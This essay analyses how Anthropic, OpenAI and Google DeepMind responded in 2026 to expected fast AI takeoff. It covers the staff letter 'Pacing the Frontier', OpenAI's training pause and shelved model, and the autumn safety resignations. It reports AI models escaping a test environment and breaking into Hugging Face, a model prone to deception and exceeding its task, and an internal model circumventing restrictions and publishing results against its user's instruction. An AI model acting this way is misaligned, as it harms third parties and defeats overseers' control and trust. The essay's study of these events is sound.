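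Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how its brake would work. Giansiracusa also saw no great leap in the evidence, because he considered AI that writes more code helpful but not revolutionary. His complaint is therefore partly that Anthropic was wrong about takeoff, not only that it was insincere.

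The share sale may explain why Anthropic published its figures in June and put the most striking one near the top, but it does not explain well the company's belief in a swift transition. Anthropic already held that belief in 2023, when it was small and no share sale was in prospect. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought the essay contained some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

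A company can also hurt itself by warning people about its own products. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer. Anthropic's warnings may have had little to do with the controls, but a company that only wanted higher sales would have had to consider the risk that its warnings would lead to restrictions.

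### What staff signed in July

OpenAI had been less alarmed than Anthropic. It had described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But in a policy document of 2 June, OpenAI said it saw only preliminary signs of such self-improvement and thought elected governments should decide the pace of AI, according to Fudan University's analysis.

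On 28 July employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. By the next day the statement had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

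The signatories included many of the people who run safety research, among them Jan Leike at Anthropic, Saachi Jain at OpenAI and Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, and Jason Wolfe said many experts thought such an explosion plausible within two years. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

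These people publicly took a fast takeoff seriously even though their employers still depended on a steady flow of releases. That is hard to explain if company jobs reliably make people gradualists, and easier if these employees were reacting to what they saw at work, as Penington's remark suggests.

But signing carried little risk, especially at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed too. OpenAI's staff were hardly defying their chief executive, Altman, who said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who took the signatures from the public list and the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

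| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff may have been more worried than Google's, or they may have felt freer to sign something their employer supported. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that some were cautious even though two of the companies approved. Nobody has published the share of safety researchers who signed, which would be more useful here than the share of all staff.

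The wording also allowed people with very different forecasts to agree. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of a sudden takeoff and one who thinks there is a 70% chance can both want the option to slow down. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares called the statement "softpedaling" and complained that it mentioned security measures and oversight as though either could restrain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it for the signatures it won. The statement shows that staff regarded fast progress as a serious possibility, but gives little indication of how likely they thought it was.

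### OpenAI slows down

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra, its next model, because Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing the release of one of its models for that reason.

Eleven days later OpenAI gave details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited Astra's abilities, rapid progress in its internal research, and an incident in July, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it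 monitored. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August.

The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Preserving a lead doesn't fit as a motive for the pause, because OpenAI was behind on revenue and paused alone.

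Other motives might explain the August pause. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, so OpenAI would have had legal and political reasons to tighten its controls whatever it thought about takeoff. Some readers Liu quoted suspected marketing, and one wondered whether other companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such claims were true. Even so, the pause is the best evidence from 2026 that safety concerns could override commercial interest, at least for a few weeks.

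Stopping after an accident, fixing the fault and starting again is much weaker evidence of a change of mind about takeoff, because OpenAI had promised to do this in 2023, when it preferred a gradual transition.

Jakub Pachocki addressed takeoff more directly in his essay of 6 September, published three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He expected recursive self-improvement and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He wanted binding safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and he admitted that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning.

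Yet he was steering OpenAI's research towards self-improvement, because he believed it was the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that this didn't mean he thought speeding up research was the right choice for the field as a whole. His strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

In 2023, OpenAI argued for building AI early on the grounds that it would make takeoff slower. In 2026, Pachocki's reasons for building it were competition and defence, which would both apply even if takeoff were very fast. He seems to have followed his evidence to an awkward conclusion in his forecast. The company's strategy stayed much the same while its reasons changed, as we would expect if the strategy had never depended much on gradualism.

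At a staff meeting that month, Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power. A pause in training could free chips for customers, so it might also have benefited OpenAI. In a policy statement that month, the company also backed international standards for when development should slow or stop.

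On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what its task allowed. The company had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

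Many customers would not want a model that deceives them, so OpenAI's safety rules partly matched its commercial interest. The delay was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The decision still counts against the view that OpenAI would release anything it could sell. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for it but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide.

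### Releasing models when progress is fast

OpenAI had again defended its policy of gradual release in July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which discussed an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff had used the model under monitoring and found that it kept trying when earlier models would have given up, including by looking for ways around its restrictions. It once posted results on a public website when its user had told it to share them only inside the company.

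OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught this behaviour. The company cut off access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

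The episode supports only part of the original argument. In 2023 OpenAI said that releasing models would teach developers about their systems and give society time to adapt. By the time of this episode, "deployment" had come to include use by the company's own staff. The developers learned something, but the public had never used the model.

It is also hard to say what result would have counted against the policy. OpenAI said that careful deployment had found the problem when the model behaved badly, but it could have said that careful deployment was safe if the model had behaved well. The attack on Hugging Face is a better test because it happened during an internal evaluation, before any decision about release. A company that releases its models in small steps can still have an accident with one it never meant to release.

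So the policy did continue after some of the reasons for it no longer applied. But OpenAI argued in July that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, and this is true whether takeoff lasts ten years or ten months. If progress is fast but continuous, small steps may be even more useful, since the alternative is for a company to build a large lead in private and then surprise everyone.

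Faster progress can leave a company too little time to study each model and repair its faults. Suppose a company used to release a model every six months and needs two months for this work. If progress speeds up and the company keeps the steps between models the same size, it has to release models more often.

| Pace of progress | Time between equal steps | Time to spare after two months of study |
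|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 1 month |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 months | None; the next model is two weeks early |

At four times the old pace, the company has to learn faster, take bigger steps or slow down. Better monitoring and AI assistance with safety research could shorten the two months, as Google DeepMind's safety researchers hoped in 2025. If they don't, anyone who believes in learning from each model should want the company to wait. Iterative deployment can therefore still work when progress is no longer gradual, but only if the company is willing to stop.

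OpenAI's record on slowing down is mixed. It stopped training for two weeks in August and shelved a model in September. In the weeks between, it released GPT-6 Astra, followed by Sol and Luna. It had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar called the pace of these releases "breakneck".

### Google DeepMind in the same months

Google DeepMind's position changed less visibly. In July its co-founder Demis Hassabis called for urgent action in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. In October he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI were "early warning shots" and that bigger ones could come within a year or two, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

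Hassabis had also shortened his timelines. He had long said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, and early in 2026 he changed his estimate to three to five years. By October, he put it at two to three years in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, according to Cheng (2026), in *Hassabis Changes His Story on AGI*, an article for the Chinese site QbitAI. His standard for AGI is high. An AI that knew only the science of 1901 would have to work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries by itself.

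In the same interview he said it would be quite wrong to regulate now something nobody fully understands yet, because bad rules would do more harm than no rules. On 1 December he welcomed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human instruction and that people must stay in control. *Burnham Warns AI May Be Nearing the Tipping Point of Self-Evolution* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reported that Hassabis called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential as AI accelerates.

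Hassabis thus followed the evidence on timelines, but he was speaking about when AGI would arrive and said little about how long takeoff would last. None of these statements committed Google to slow anything down. Google also had less reason than its rivals to impress new investors, since it has been publicly listed for over twenty years and has other large businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both filed to sell shares in 2026, gave more dramatic warnings. That fits the idea that warnings attract money, although with only three companies it could easily be a coincidence.

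### Anthropic's November filing

Anthropic said in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

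In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, while METR, its outside reviewer, thought it plausible that the company had already passed the threshold. Over the next three months Anthropic moved closer to METR's view and adopted a faster forecast. Because it based the change on expectations, it didn't have to admit that the August statement had been too reassuring.

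The filing is somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed than the June essay, which nobody required them to write. Companies can be sued for hiding important risks in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have had to include the sentence whether or not it helped sell shares. However, the filing came nine days before the shares began trading, and investors could read the sentence as a promise of growth.

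### The autumn departures

Some staff thought the companies' response to faster progress was inadequate. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that public attention to AI risk then surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the stakes but stayed at the company. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

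By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI said in response that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports. The August pause and the shelved model give that response some support but don't address the complaint about culture.

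These resignations suggest that people who become alarmed enough may leave, so the staff who remain are a selected group. The resignations are weaker evidence about belief in gradual takeoff, because the reported complaints were about danger and conduct, and someone who expects a gradual takeoff could have made either complaint.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took his advice, the companies' staff would appear to become more gradualist even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 30 people in a safety team of 100 expect a fast takeoff. If half of those 30 leave, along with a tenth of the other 70, the share expecting a fast takeoff falls from 30% to 19%. A survey taken afterwards would find a much bigger gap between company staff and outsiders, partly because the people who left would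 now count as outsiders.
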